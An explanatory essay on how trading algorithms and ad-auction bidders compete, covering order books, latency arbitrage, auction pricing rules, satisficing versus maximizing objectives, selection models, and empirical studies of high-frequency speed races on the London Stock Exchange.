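# Head-to-head selection among algorithms in high-frequency trading and ad auctions

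## How trading algorithms and ad bidders compete

In high-frequency trading and online advertising auctions, computer programs compete directly with one another, and no person approves each decision. The programs buy and sell shares on a stock exchange, or bid in an ad auction for the chance to show one advertisement to one person. Both markets have worked this way for about two decades, and their history bears on whether agents that seek as much as they can get displace agents that seek less.

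An advertiser's program might stop bidding once it has spent the day's budget, and a trading program might cap the number of shares it holds. Such programs have a bounded aim, meaning an objective with a target, budget or limit beyond which they don't pursue more. One might expect competition to eliminate them, because a rival with no such limit can take what they leave and use the proceeds to grow. Some people expect the same to happen among AI agents. If they are right, the effect should be visible in markets that algorithms already run.

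Stock exchanges and ad auctions pick winners differently. An exchange favours the best price and, among equal prices, the earliest order. An ad auction generally favours the highest bid that arrives before a deadline.

### The limit order book

Traders send a stock exchange electronic orders to buy or sell some number of shares at a stated price. The exchange's matching engine, the software that pairs buyers with sellers, executes a trade when two orders are compatible. An unmatched order can stay on a list, called the limit order book, until a match arrives or its owner cancels it.

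Judge Rosenbaum (2026), in *Citadel Securities LLC v. U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission*, a ruling of a US federal appeals court, explains trading with a stock that one firm offers to sell at $50.00 and bids to buy at $49.95. With a few invented orders around those prices, the book might have four lines:

| Side | Price | Shares | Owner | Arrival (microseconds after 10:00) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
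| Offer to sell | $50.00 | 30 | Firm B | 310 |
| Offer to sell | $50.00 | 20 | Firm A | 250 |
| Bid to buy | $49.95 | 20 | Firm A | 250 |
| Bid to buy | $49.94 | 40 | Firm C | 120 |

The spread is the gap between the best bid and the best offer, here five cents. Prices move in fixed steps called ticks. If the tick is one cent, this spread is five ticks wide.

All three firms are liquidity providers because each has posted a standing offer to buy or sell. A trader who sends in an order to buy 20 shares at $50.00 accepts such an offer, trades at once, and is a liquidity taker. If another taker then sells 20 shares to firm A at $49.95, firm A has bought and sold the same number of shares and made five cents on each, or $1 in total. Market makers specialise in this, quoting on both sides of the book all day. The roles describe orders more than firms, since, as Rosenbaum points out, a trader can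 switch between providing and taking at any time.

Time priority decides which provider gets the trade. The order to buy 20 shares at $50.00 goes entirely to firm A. Firm B sells nothing because its offer, at the same price, arrived 60 microseconds (millionths of a second) later. Had the order been for 30 shares, firm A would have sold its 20 and firm B the other 10. Firm B can get ahead by offering at $49.99, which earns it a cent less per share but puts it first in line whatever its arrival time. It can also try to arrive earlier next time.

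Sometimes only the second option is available. In Rosenbaum's example, the market maker then narrows its quotes to $49.97 and $49.98. Takers gain two cents a share on either side, and the market maker's margin shrinks to one cent. With a one-cent tick, no rival can post a better price without trading against the quote already there. Rivals can only join the queue, where their place depends on when they arrive.

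### Latency and colocation

Arrival time matters partly because prices move. The United States has 29 registered securities exchanges, and many stocks trade on several of them. When a price moves on one exchange, market makers have to change their quotes on the others. Latency is the time between an event and the arrival of an algorithm's order in response. It includes the time for the news to reach the firm, for the algorithm to work out a response, and for the order to reach the exchange where the firm wants to act. According to Rosenbaum, information takes 185 to 341 microseconds to pass between the exchanges' data centres in New Jersey. Light takes about five microseconds to travel through a kilometre of glass fibre, so distance alone explains a good part of that time.

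When a slow market maker's quote goes out of date, a faster trader can trade against it at a nearly certain profit before the market maker updates it. This is called latency arbitrage, and it leads firms to spend heavily on cutting their latency. The basic step is colocation, in which a firm rents space for its servers inside the exchange's data centre so that its orders travel metres instead of kilometres. Firms also buy the exchanges' direct data feeds, send signals by microwave (which travels faster through air than light does through glass), and build their trading logic into specialised chips. A trader with a faster connection can win a trade over one with a better price forecast.

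The firms best known for this are high-frequency traders, or HFTs. According to the Congressional Research Service's *High-Frequency Trading* (2014), the term has no precise legal or regulatory definition. It ordinarily means a firm whose algorithms trade very often, hold positions briefly and end the day owning about as much as they started with. Many HFTs are market makers, which supply almost all the open orders in some markets, such as options (contracts giving the right to buy or sell a security at a set price). Rosenbaum reports that market makers account for more than 99 percent of open orders and quotes on US options exchanges, and that a single firm, Citadel Securities, accounts for about 30 percent of trading volume in options on shares. One move in a stock can require new prices for hundreds or thousands of its options, too many for a human trader to update in time.

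### One ad impression, from page load to sale

Suppose someone opens a news article on a phone, and the page has an empty space for an ad. Showing one ad there, once, to this reader is an impression. The news site, or publisher, wants to sell the impression while the page loads. IAB Tech Lab, which writes technical standards for the advertising industry, set out the steps of this sale in a June 2026 document. *IAB Tech Lab finally defines what a programmatic auction actually is* (2026), an article from the trade news site PPC Land, goes through them.

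The publisher's ad server, the software that fills the ad space, first checks whether an advertiser has already bought the space directly. If not, requests go out to several ad exchanges at once. Each exchange checks that the seller is authorized to sell the space, then sends a bid request to the demand-side platforms it works with, which are software that bids on behalf of many advertisers. According to Google's *Introduction to real-time bidding (RTB)*, the request includes the page's address, the reader's location, an encrypted identifier for the reader, and any restrictions on which advertisers may appear. Under the industry's common protocol, as described in PPC Land's *Real-time bidding*, the exchange can also state a minimum price, how the winner's price will be set, and how many milliseconds it will wait for an answer.

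The buying platform now looks for campaigns that fit, estimates what the impression is worth to each, and either declines or sends back a bid with the ad to display. Bids are in dollars per thousand impressions, so a $5 bid offers half a cent for this one. The exchange rejects bids that are late or technically invalid, then those below the minimum price or from advertisers the publisher has blocked, and picks a winner from the rest. The winning bid may still not buy the impression, because the ad server compares it with the winners from other exchanges before making the final choice, and the reader may have left the page by then.

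Google waits between 80 and 1,000 milliseconds for a bid, depending on the format and the type of auction, and excludes later bids. The whole process typically takes less than a tenth of a second, according to the *MRC Digital Advertising Auction Transparency Standards* (2026), disclosure rules from the Media Rating Council, an American body that audits audience measurement. Amazon Web Services, which sells a private network for bidding traffic, says most auctions must finish within 200 to 300 milliseconds.

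Those times are about a thousand times longer than the ones that decide trades on an exchange, and speed matters for a different reason. An ad bid that arrives after 20 milliseconds has no priority over one that arrives after 70, provided both meet the deadline. In the sample auction in Google's *Real-time Bidding*, a guide for companies that build bidders, the highest bid wins. A faster connection helps a bidder miss fewer auctions and gives it more time to compute. PPC Land reports that the advertising company Yieldmo cut its timeouts by more than 80 percent on Amazon's network. In April 2026 a buying platform named Bedrock adopted something close to colocation, running its bidder inside the infrastructure of the ad exchange Index Exchange with an execution window of under five milliseconds.

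IAB Tech Lab notes that few ad auctions are decided on price alone. A publisher may put its own direct sales first, for instance, or a broadcaster may have promised to keep two rival brands out of the same ad break. According to the Media Rating Council, most auction-based spending goes through "closed-loop" auctions rather than open exchanges. In closed-loop auctions, which are used in search, social media and online retail, one company runs every function. These auctions typically weigh an ad's relevance and quality alongside the bid.

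### What the winner pays

In an example from PPC Land, three bidders offer $8, $5 and $3 per thousand for the same impression. The highest bidder wins in both first-price and second-price auctions. In a first-price auction, it pays its own bid of $8. In a second-price auction, it pays the next highest bid, but ad exchanges that used this rule usually added a cent, so it would pay $5.01.

The two rules call for different bids. Suppose the impression is worth $8 to the top bidder. Under the second-price rule, it bids $8, pays $5.01 and gains $2.99. Bidding $6 would have won at the same price, so a lower bid has no advantage, and bidding $4 would have lost the auction and the profit. Bidding $10 changes the result only if a rival has bid between $8 and $10, and then the winner pays more than the impression is worth. In a single auction of this kind, with no budget to ration, a bidder does best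 by bidding exactly what the impression is worth to it.

Under the first-price rule, the same $8 bid, equal to the impression's value, wins but leaves no profit. A bid of $5.01 would have won with a $2.99 profit, but the bidder cannot see the other bids and has to guess. A $6 bid earns $2 if every rival bids less, but loses if one bids $6.50. Buying platforms automate the guess with bid shading, which means bidding below value to keep a profit when winning. A program built to maximize profit will therefore often bid less, and win fewer impressions, than one built to maximize volume.

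Open exchanges for display advertising (banners and similar ads on web pages and in apps) used second-price auctions for years, then moved to first-price auctions between 2017 and 2019. Google made the last major switch, which did not affect its search and YouTube auctions.

### What these markets can and cannot reveal

Two trading algorithms or ad bidders compete for the same 20 shares or the same ad impression at the same moment, and usually only one gets it. They also meet again almost immediately. PubMatic, a single ad exchange company, handles about 2.7 trillion bid requests a day, according to PPC Land. This volume makes small advantages measurable. If two bidders were otherwise evenly matched and their contests were independent, an edge of a tenth of a percentage point in one bidder's win rate would be about twice the size of random noise after a million contests, and twenty times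 its size after a hundred million. Real contests are not independent, since the same news or holiday affects thousands of them together, so small advantages are harder to detect than these figures suggest. They are still far easier to detect than among most businesses, such as supermarkets, which differ in location, reputation and luck and compete only indirectly.

The outcomes are also recorded. US exchanges and brokers report each stock and options order, from its creation to its execution or cancellation, to a database called the Consolidated Audit Trail. The database received 109 trillion events in 2022 and 154 trillion in 2024, according to a March 2026 order of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets. In advertising, exchanges can notify a buying platform of each win and loss, with a reason for the loss. Google's *2026 Authorized Buyers releases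 archive* (2026) lists 19 October 2026 as the date for extending these notices to all its app and web traffic. Neither set of records is fully public. Researchers mostly see what a regulator, a court or a company has chosen to release, and the Media Rating Council warns that even participants may know little about how the closed-loop auctions operate.

A more basic difficulty is that people own these algorithms. Owners choose the objective, pay for the server space and cables, and rewrite the code when results disappoint them. In ad auctions, advertisers and their agents choose the bidding strategy, and the software can change quickly. PPC Land reports that Adform, an advertising technology company, has sold a bidding product since 2021 whose algorithm it retrains several times a day. An algorithm's survival also depends as much on its owner's money as on its code. In letters that Rosenbaum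 cites, one options market maker said it spent $10 million a year or more just to reduce its losses to faster traders, and another, Volant Trading, said the rising cost of keeping up had forced it out of the business. Volant's algorithms disappeared because the firm could not justify that cost, which is no evidence that they sought too little profit. A firm's survival is just as hard to interpret, because the firm can hold its market share for ten years while its programmers replace every cautious algorithm it once ran.

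## What it means for an algorithm to be less aggressive and to lose share

Traders and researchers use the word "aggressive" in at least four senses, only one of which concerns how much an algorithm tries to get. "Losing" is also ambiguous, because an algorithm can lose trades while gaining profit.

### Four senses of "aggressive"

In research on trading, aggressiveness mostly means order aggressiveness, the fraction of a trader's volume in which it takes liquidity instead of providing it. This is easy to compute because an exchange records which side of each trade had the standing offer. *Risk and Return in High Frequency Trading* (Baron, Brogaard and Kirilenko, 2014) computes it for a futures contract on the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, using records from August 2010 to August 2012. The paper classifies a high-frequency trader as Aggressive if it takes liquidity in more than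 60 percent of its volume and Passive if it does so in less than 20 percent. Of the 85 high-frequency traders in the study, 18 were Aggressive, 28 were Passive and 39 fell in between.

An algorithm can also be aggressive on price. A market maker can compete harder by narrowing its spread, without taking any liquidity, and an ad bidder can compete harder by shading its bids less. An algorithm can also be aggressive by taking more risk, such as holding 1,000 contracts where a rival would hold 100.

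Aim aggressiveness is how far an algorithm's objective pushes it to seek more profit, volume or wins without a stopping point. The expectation that competition removes bounded aims applies only to this sense of aggressiveness, and the other three senses don't reliably indicate how aggressive an algorithm's aim is.

A market maker that only posts offers has zero order aggressiveness, even if its code maximizes profit without limit. Menkveld, in *High Frequency Trading and the New-Market Makers*, studied a large HFT close to this description. About 80 percent of its trades were passive, and it took part in 14.4 percent of all trades. Per trade, it earned €1.55 on the spread and lost €0.68 on its positions, leaving €0.87. Those trades could have come from a program with no limit on its profit or from one that stopped at a daily target.

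A sniper with a strict position limit is the reverse case. It takes liquidity in nearly every trade, but its code prevents it from holding more than a set number of contracts. Baron and colleagues found that HFTs generally keep to sharp maximum positions, such as exactly 100 or 200 contracts. A position of 200 contracts was worth about $10 million. The average HFT in the sample traded 36,000 contracts a day, 180 times a 200-contract limit, because it kept selling what it had bought and buying again. A position limit therefore restricts what the firm can lose at any one moment much more than what it can earn in a day.

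An ad bidder that spends its whole budget and then stops is harder to classify. Suppose two programs each have $1,000 a day. One buys as many clicks as it can, and the other buys 500 clicks and stops. When clicks cost $2, both spend $1,000 on 500 clicks, and their records are identical. When the price falls to $1.25, the first buys 800 clicks, while the second still buys 500 and leaves $375 unspent. Only the second has a target beyond which more clicks have no value. The first stops because it runs out of money, and if its owner raises the budget whenever clicks pay for themselves, program and owner together have no fixed number of clicks at which they stop.

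### Satisficers and maximizers

The economist Herbert Simon introduced the word "satisficing" in 1956 to mean settling on an option that is good enough instead of searching for the best one. He reasoned that decision makers often lack the information or computing power to find the best. In his Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations* (1978), Simon counted finding the optimum of a simplified problem as one way to satisfice. By that standard, nearly every trading algorithm is a satisficer, because its model of the market is simplified.

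Under a narrower definition that fits the question about competition, a satisficer is an algorithm that does not seek success beyond a set level, and a maximizer is one with no such limit. If x is the day's profit and T is the target, a maximizer scores the day as x and a satisficer scores it as the smaller of x and T. With a target of $10,000, a satisficer scores a $50,000 day the same as a $10,000 day.

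Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, followed the economist Gerhard Tintner in pointing out that "maximize profit" is no guide to action when each action has a range of possible results. One action may have both a higher average profit and a wider spread of outcomes than another, so neither is the maximum. A programmer has to pick a rule for ranking them, such as average profit minus a penalty for risk. A heavy penalty makes the algorithm cautious, but it is still a maximizer because it always prefers a higher average profit at the same risk.

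Order type doesn't reveal whether an algorithm is a maximizer or a satisficer, because either kind may post or take offers. A maximizer posts offers when the spread pays better than a fast trade would. A satisficer that is short of its target near the end of the day may take whatever offers it can find. Baron and colleagues also found that large buy-and-hold institutions took liquidity in 58 percent of the contracts they traded in August 2010, compared with 12 percent for Passive HFTs. A pension fund's program that must stop after buying 2,000 contracts may still look far more aggressive than a market maker with no stopping point. Better evidence would be the objective written in the code, or a record of what the program does after it reaches a target or receives a larger budget.

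### Four measures of losing

An algorithm can lose share of volume, profit or contests won, or it can leave the market. Suppose bidders X and Y compete in first-price auctions for 1,000 blocks of ad impressions, each worth $8 to either of them. At first both bid $6 and each wins half. Then Y starts bidding $7.50 on 600 of the blocks and stops bidding on the rest.

| Bidder | Blocks won before | Profit before | Blocks won after | Profit after |
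|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 500 | $1,000 | 400 | $800 |
| Y | 500 | $1,000 | 600 | $300 |

X's share of volume falls from 50 to 40 percent, while its share of profit rises from 50 to 73 percent. X earns $200 less, so an algorithm's share of profit can rise while its profit falls. Y now wins every auction it enters, and X wins only 40 percent of those it enters.

Here the share of contests won equals the share of volume because all the blocks are the same size. The two can differ on an exchange, where a fast trader might win a hundred races for one contract each and lose one race for 500 contracts. Shares and totals can move in opposite directions in real markets as well. In the futures data of Baron and colleagues, the number of contracts that HFTs traded fell by about a quarter over two years, while their share of volume rose slightly.

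Exit is a less clear measure than it sounds because it depends on who counts as present. Baron and colleagues treat each trading account as a firm, though several HFTs had more than one trading desk. They also count an account as an HFT in a given month only if its median daily volume was above 5,000 contracts. An account whose median falls to 4,900 therefore drops out of the sample even though its algorithm is still trading.

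### How fast a share shrinks

The basic equation of selection covers two types. Let cautious algorithms hold a share p of volume and bold ones hold the rest, 1 − p. If the bold type's volume grows at rate g₁ and the cautious type's at rate g₂, then

ln(p / (1 − p)) after time t = ln(p / (1 − p)) at the start − s × t, where s = g₁ − g₂.

Over time t, growth multiplies the bold type's volume by e^(g₁t) and the cautious type's by e^(g₂t), so the ratio of cautious to bold is multiplied by e^(−st), where s = g₁ − g₂. Because this factor depends only on the difference in growth rates, the cautious type can grow every month and still lose share.

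Suppose the cautious type starts with half the market. The ratio of its share to the bold type's share is then 1, and it falls to 1/9 by the time the cautious type has a tenth of the market. The fall takes ln 9 / s, or about 2.2 / s. If s is 0.1 a month, meaning that bold algorithms grow about ten percentage points a month faster, the fall takes 22 months. If s is 0.01 a month, it takes 220 months, or more than 18 years. Falling from a tenth to a hundredth takes ln 11 / s, which is 24 months at the faster rate. The share never reaches zero in this equation, so the cautious type disappears completely only if something else removes it, such as a fixed cost that a small firm can't cover.

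The equation can also be used to estimate s from a change in share. If a type's share falls from 40 to 30 percent in a year, the log of the ratio drops from −0.41 to −0.85, so s is about 0.037 a month. This estimate measures how fast the type lost share but doesn't identify the cause.

### Whether markets select maximizers

The usual explanation for differences in growth is profit. Alchian argued that firms with positive profits survive and firms with losses disappear, whether the result came from reasoning or luck. In his example, thousands of travellers leave Chicago on roads picked at random, and only one road has petrol stations. Soon only the people on that road are still travelling. Alchian stressed that firms need positive profits to survive, not maximum profits. Survival depends on a firm's position relative to its actual competitors, just as the fastest runner wins a race even if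 all the runners loaf.

Milton Friedman made a stronger claim than Alchian in 1953, in a passage quoted in *Optimality and Natural Selection in Markets* (Blume and Easley, 2002). He argued that firms whose behaviour happens to be consistent with maximizing returns prosper and gain resources to expand, while other firms lose resources unless outsiders supply more. Economists may assume that firms maximize returns, in his view, because that assumption sums up the conditions for survival. A satisficer should therefore shrink in Friedman's account, whereas in Alchian's it can last indefinitely if its rivals are no better.

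Later work found that Friedman's conclusion needs extra assumptions. In *Pursuing the Evolutionary Agenda in Economics and Management Research*, Winter (2016) recalls testing it with simple models of an evolving industry in a dissertation finished in 1964, and finding that it depended on several issues Friedman had not mentioned. Schaffer argues in *Are profit-maximisers the best survivors?* that the conclusion can fail when firms have market power, because a firm that gives up some profit may hurt its profit-maximizing rivals more than itself.

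In Blume and Easley's model, firms can grow only by reinvesting their own earnings. If two owners are equally patient and one firm consistently earns a higher return by maximizing profit, it drives the other out. When owners differ in patience, they also differ in how much they reinvest, so survival depends on one plus the return, multiplied by the owner's discount factor (the weight the owner gives to next year's consumption relative to this year's). An owner with a factor of 0.96 and a 4 percent return has a product of 0.96 × 1.04, or 0.998, while one with a factor of 0.94 and a 5 percent return has a product of 0.987. If those figures persisted, the first owner's firm would take over despite its lower return.

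A satisficer's growth depends on whether its target is a fixed dollar amount or a percentage of capital. A program that earns $100,000 a month on $1 million of capital and reinvests it grows by 10 percent in the first month. If the target stays at $100,000, growth falls to 5 percent a month by the time the capital reaches $2 million. A target of 10 percent a month would not slow growth in this way.

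The model's conclusion is much weaker once outsiders can invest. Blume and Easley give examples in which investors with mistaken expectations grow richer and keep funding firms that don't maximize profits. They also quote a warning from a 1982 book by Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter that the ranking of decision rules by profitability may change with market conditions, which means s in the equation may not stay constant. For example, as snipers drive out slow market makers, they have fewer stale quotes to trade against, so their advantage could shrink.

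### Selection, adaptation, imitation and replacement

A market can become more aggressive without any selection. Suppose two trading accounts each have half the volume, and one takes liquidity in 20 percent of its trades and the other in 80 percent, so the market average is 50 percent. A year later, the average is 62 percent. Selection could have caused this if neither algorithm changed but the more aggressive account grew to 70 percent of volume. The average could also have risen without selection, if each account kept its half of the volume while their rates rose to 32 and 92 percent. Market totals are the same in both cases, so only records for each account can distinguish them.

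Alchian drew this distinction between the environment selecting, or "adopting", some firms and firms adapting to it. In one example, every businessman says in a survey that higher wages did not change how many workers he employs. The average firm could still end up using less labour, because firms that already used less have lower costs and survive more often. For Alchian, adaptation includes trial and error and copying successful rivals. *Evolutionary Theorizing in Economics* (Nelson and Winter, 2002) likewise describes firms' routines as the product of both learning and selection.

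Owners can also replace one program with another. To an outside observer, this looks the same as a program retraining itself or copying a rival, since in each case the same account starts trading differently. Baron and colleagues could not have distinguished these cases, because their data identify accounts, not code. Doing so would require a dated history of each program's code, settings and objective. Copying should appear in that history as a change that follows a rival's success and resembles what the rival does. For a replacement, one would also need to know the owner's reason, because an owner might drop a cautious program in response to competition, after it lost money to bolder rivals, or for an unrelated reason such as a change in regulation.

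Records of money paid into and out of each account would also help, since an account can grow from its owner's capital instead of its own profits. Even with those records, a few long-lived winners would be little evidence of skill. Alchian uses an example from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second for eight hours a day. Each pair plays until the winner of the first toss loses the lead. After ten years, about a hundred pairs would still be playing by luck alone. Alchian concluded that nobody can infer skill from a firm's survival without knowing how many firms started.

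## Speed races and why slower traders lose them

A trading firm can improve its odds by getting its orders to the exchange sooner. A strong reason to pay for that speed is latency arbitrage, or sniping, which means trading against out-of-date quotes and requires no private information or better forecast. In *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, Budish, Cramton and Shim (2013) modelled these races and measured the profit at stake in one of them.

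### A model of sniping

In the model, one stock trades on a limit order book, and everyone can see a signal of its value, such as the price of a closely related security. The signal occasionally jumps up or down. Investors arrive at random, each wanting to buy or sell one share immediately. Several equally fast trading firms compete. One quotes a bid and an offer for one share, and the others wait for the signal to jump.

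All the firms see a price jump at the same moment. The quoting firm sends a message to cancel its old quote, and each of the others sends an order to trade against it. The exchange processes messages one at a time, so only the first to arrive matters. With five firms, the quoting firm loses four races in five on average, even though it is as fast and as well informed as its rivals.

The spread has to cover those losses. Let λ be the number of investors who arrive each minute, μ the number of jumps, J the size of a jump, and h the half-spread, which is the gap between the stock's value and either quote. The quoting firm earns h from each investor. A successful sniper gains J − h, because it pays h more than the old value for a share now worth J more. With N firms, the expected incomes per minute are

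quoting firm: λh − μ(J − h) × (N − 1)/N

each sniper: μ(J − h) × 1/N

If quoting earned more than sniping, a sniper would offer a slightly narrower spread and take over the quoting. If it earned less, the quoting firm would switch to sniping, and whoever quoted next would ask for a wider spread. The spread settles where the two incomes are equal, which gives

λh = μ(J − h)

In words, the spread income from investors equals the total sniping prize, however many firms compete for it.

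Suppose 10 investors arrive each minute and the value jumps twice a minute by 2 cents. Then 10h = 2 × (2 − h), so the half-spread h is 1/3 cent and the prize is 3.33 cents a minute. With five firms, each of the four snipers expects a fifth of the prize, or 0.67 cents. The quoting firm collects 3.33 cents from investors and loses 2.67 to snipers, so it also keeps 0.67. Without sniping, competition would push the spread in this model to zero.

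A slow firm can quote too, as Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021) show in *Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"*. Its cancellations always arrive too late, so fast firms snipe its quotes at every price jump. At the same half-spread of 1/3 cent, it collects 3.33 cents a minute from investors and loses the same amount to snipers, so it breaks even. The five fast firms all snipe and still make 0.67 cents a minute each, so they have no reason to push the slow firm out. The slow firm would lose every race if it tried to snipe.

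Each fast firm earns 0.67 cents a minute before paying for speed. Suppose staying fast costs 0.5 cents a minute. If all five firms pay, each keeps 0.17 cents. If none pays, they are equally slow, split the same prize and keep 0.67 cents each. But if only one pays, it can win every race against a slow quoting firm and keep 2.83 cents. Each firm therefore has a reason to pay, although all five would be better off if none did. Budish and colleagues describe this as a prisoner's dilemma.

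If more firms can join the race, they will keep joining until the cost of speed uses up the whole prize. Investors pay that whole cost through the spread, and fast firms break even just as slow ones do, so losing every race doesn't necessarily make a slow firm grow more slowly than a fast one. But any further cost, such as salaries, would make the slow firm lose money unless it could charge a wider spread.

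### A prize that does not shrink

Budish and colleagues looked for arbitrage opportunities between two securities that follow the S&P 500 index, a futures contract traded in Chicago and a fund traded in New York. Over an hour or even a minute, the two prices move almost identically. Over a millisecond in 2011, the correlation between their movements was close to zero, because each security has its own order book and news takes time to travel between the cities. Whenever one price moves first, a fast trader can buy the security that has become relatively cheap and sell the other.

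The median opportunity shrank from 97 milliseconds in 2005 to 7 milliseconds in 2011, while the median profit per unit traded stayed at about 0.08 index points. The number of opportunities rose and fell with market volatility. Budish and colleagues estimated the available profit from this pair of securities alone at about $75 million a year.

The profit stayed the same because faster trading changes who closes a price gap and how soon, but not how large the gap is. If a firm cuts its reaction time from 50 milliseconds to 10, it makes a trade that a slower rival would have made, at the same profit. The rival can win the trade back by reacting in 9. The next improvement in speed is therefore worth as much as the last one, unlike in most businesses, where competition for an easy profit reduces it until firms stop investing.

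A firm can therefore fall behind its rivals even if its own speed stays the same. In 2005, a trader who needed 50 milliseconds to react would have found at least half of the opportunities still open. By 2011, at least half closed within 7 milliseconds. In 2010, Spread Networks finished a nearly straight cable between New York and Chicago, at an estimated cost of $300 million, which cut the round trip from 16 milliseconds to 13. One industry observer said that anyone trading in both markets "has to be on this line, or they're dead". Within three years, microwave links had cut the time to 8.5 milliseconds and made the cable obsolete.

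The prize for winning a speed race may be less stable in other markets. *A Truckload of Satoshis* (2026) tracks a form of arbitrage on the cryptocurrency exchanges Binance and Kraken, measuring the delay between the first and second trade in each sequence. On Binance, the largest concentration of volume in one type of sequence moved from delays of 70–80 milliseconds to under 10. Profit per sequence also fell. The paper hypothesizes that this happened because more arbitrageurs were competing. If so, traders competed away some of the prize as they got faster.

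### Counting races in London

The S&P 500 data show how long opportunities lasted, but not who tried to take them and failed. If five firms try to buy from the same stale offer, the first gets the shares. The other four have usually sent "immediate-or-cancel" orders, which expire if they cannot trade on arrival, so those orders never appear in the order book. If the offer's owner tried to cancel it too late, the book doesn't show that either. But the exchange sends every loser a message reporting the failure, and Aquilina and colleagues collected these messages to identify losers as well as winners.

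The UK's Financial Conduct Authority used its legal powers to get the messages from the London Stock Exchange. The data contain about 2.2 billion messages from 43 trading days between August and October 2015. They cover the FTSE 350, an index of the 350 largest listed companies in the UK. A single clock at the outer edge of the exchange's network recorded when each message arrived. After a message reaches that point, the trader's own speed no longer matters.

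Aquilina and colleagues counted a race when at least two participants acted on the same stock, at the same price and on the same side of the order book. At least one had to be trying to trade rather than cancel, and at least one had to succeed and one to fail. Their messages had to arrive so close together that the later sender could not have been responding to the earlier one. The exchange typically took about 150 microseconds to process a message and report the result, and the fastest traders needed another 29 microseconds to respond. The window for a race therefore averaged about 200 microseconds, with an upper limit of 500.

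By this definition, the average stock in the FTSE 100, which covers the 100 largest companies, had 537 races a day, or about one a minute. Chance could not explain this number, because if messages had arrived at random, only about four pairs a day would have fallen within even the 500-microsecond limit. Stocks of the next 250 companies averaged 70 races a day, and some had hardly any.

The winner most often beat the first loser by 5 to 10 microseconds, and the median margin was 46 microseconds. Random delays inside the exchange matter at this scale, and the message that arrived later won about 4 percent of races. Races in an average FTSE 100 stock took up a total of 0.043 seconds of the trading day, but about 22 percent of the trading volume in FTSE 100 stocks took place during races.

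Few researchers can repeat this count. *Auctioning Time to Mitigate Latency Races* (2025) points out that exchanges own their message data and that getting it may require a regulator's powers, whereas failed attempts on blockchains are public. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI*, a September 2026 survey of trading research, still cited the London study as the direct measurement of races.

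More recent public data offer indirect signs that the races continue. *Bridging the Reality Gap in Limit Order Book Simulation* (Noble, Rosenbaum and Souilmi, 2026) examines four large US stocks from December 2023 to December 2025. The time gaps between consecutive order book events cluster around the exchange's round-trip latency, which is the time it takes for news of an event to leave the exchange and for a fast trader's response to arrive. This would be expected if several traders were racing to react to the same event. However, a single fast trader could also produce such a gap, and the public feed does not show the traders who lost.

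Maciejewski (2026), in *Packets, Transactions and Queues*, followed a Nasdaq-100 futures contract for more than a year. The exchange's matching engine often processed consecutive transactions less than a microsecond apart. The activity just after trades looked like a race, but Maciejewski did not try to explain why the orders arrived so close together. Neither dataset can show how many races there were or which firms lost them.

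### What the races cost

Most races are for very little money. Aquilina and colleagues valued each one by comparing the race price with the midpoint between the best bid and offer ten seconds later. The average race in a FTSE 100 stock was worth about half a tick per share, or £2 in total. About a fifth of races showed a loss after one second, so sniping carries some risk.

Across the whole sample, race profits came to about £132,000 a day, or 0.42 basis points (hundredths of a percent) of all trading volume. That is £42 for every £1 million traded. Aquilina and colleagues also estimated how much investors would save if a different market design, such as frequent batch auctions, removed the races. They divided race profits, which were 0.53 basis points of non-race volume, by the spread that takers paid outside races, which was just over 3 basis points of the same volume. This gave an estimated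 saving of about 17 percent in the cost of trading.

The study's estimate of about $5 billion a year comes from applying the 0.42 basis points to worldwide share trading in 2018, which gives $4.8 billion. This is the total that traders could win in races, before subtracting what they spend on cables and chips.

Races were frequent in the London data under every plausible definition, which is hard to reconcile with the 2016 claim by Bill Harts, who headed a lobby group for high-frequency traders, that "widespread latency arbitrage is a myth". The amount of money is much less certain because it depends on the time window used to define a race. With a window of 50 microseconds, the average FTSE 100 stock has 297 races a day, the cost falls to 0.20 basis points, and the global estimate is $2.3 billion. With a window of 3 milliseconds, the figures rise to 800 races, 0.74 basis points and $8.4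 billion. A long window may include traders who were responding to one another. A short one leaves out slower participants in real races, and no window captures firms that saw they were too late and sent nothing.

The global figure also depends on London's ratio of race profits to volume holding everywhere. That ratio could be too low for the United States, where the same stock trades on many exchanges and one quote has more chances to lag behind another. The estimate leaves out futures, options, bonds and currencies.

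One could also object to valuing shares at the midpoint, because a sniper who had to sell immediately would get only the lower bid price. Aquilina and colleagues reply that sniping firms often quote as well, so they can close a position without paying the spread. Not all races begin with news from elsewhere. In about 12 percent of races, the best price had just improved for takers, which suggests that firms were racing for an attractive new order rather than a stale one.

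### Who wins, and who keeps quoting

Six firms won 82 percent of the FTSE 100 races and accounted for 85 percent of the losses. The most successful firm came first in 21 percent of races and was the first loser in 18 percent. The firm with the second most wins came first in 18 percent and was the first loser in 27 percent. The result of any one race among the fastest firms was therefore partly luck, as in the model. Slower firms were rarely winners or first losers.

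About 90 percent of races ended with a successful trade against the quote, and only 10 percent with a successful cancellation. The average race had 3.3 participants, so a quoting firm as fast as the snipers would have cancelled in time in roughly 30 percent of races. The lower actual rate fits the version of the model in which slow firms do much of the quoting.

The six firms were not all alike. Four of them mostly sniped, while the other two also quoted heavily:

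| Share of FTSE 100 race activity | Four firms that mostly take | Two balanced firms | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Races won | 54% | 28% | about 20% |
| Liquidity taken | 57% | 22% | about 20% |
| Successful cancellations | 21% | 61% | about 20% |
| Liquidity provided | 11% | 31% | 58% |

Firms outside the top six supplied 58 percent of the liquidity traded in races. About a third of all race volume, the largest single flow, came from the four taking firms trading against these slower participants. Dark pools, which are private trading venues that do not display their orders, show a similar imbalance. *Engineered Simultaneity* (2026) cites a study in which high-frequency traders were on the profitable side of 96 to 99 percent of dark-pool trades at out-of-date prices.

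The 58 percent partly reflects slower participants' losses, since a quote counts towards it only if someone traded against it in a race. It is also evidence that these participants survive. By 2015, the median S&P 500 arbitrage opportunity had lasted less than 10 milliseconds for years, yet slower participants were still posting most of the quotes that fast firms hit. If losing races had been enough to drive them out, the fast firms would have been sniping mainly one another.

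These survivors include everyone outside the top six, and some were probably brokers' programs buying or selling shares for pension funds rather than slow market makers. For such a program, an occasional bad price is a cost of completing the order and doesn't threaten a trading business. Firms outside the top six supplied 71 percent of the liquidity in races that followed an attractive new order, which is consistent with this explanation. The data cover only nine weeks, too short a period to tell whether the slower group's share was stable or shrinking.

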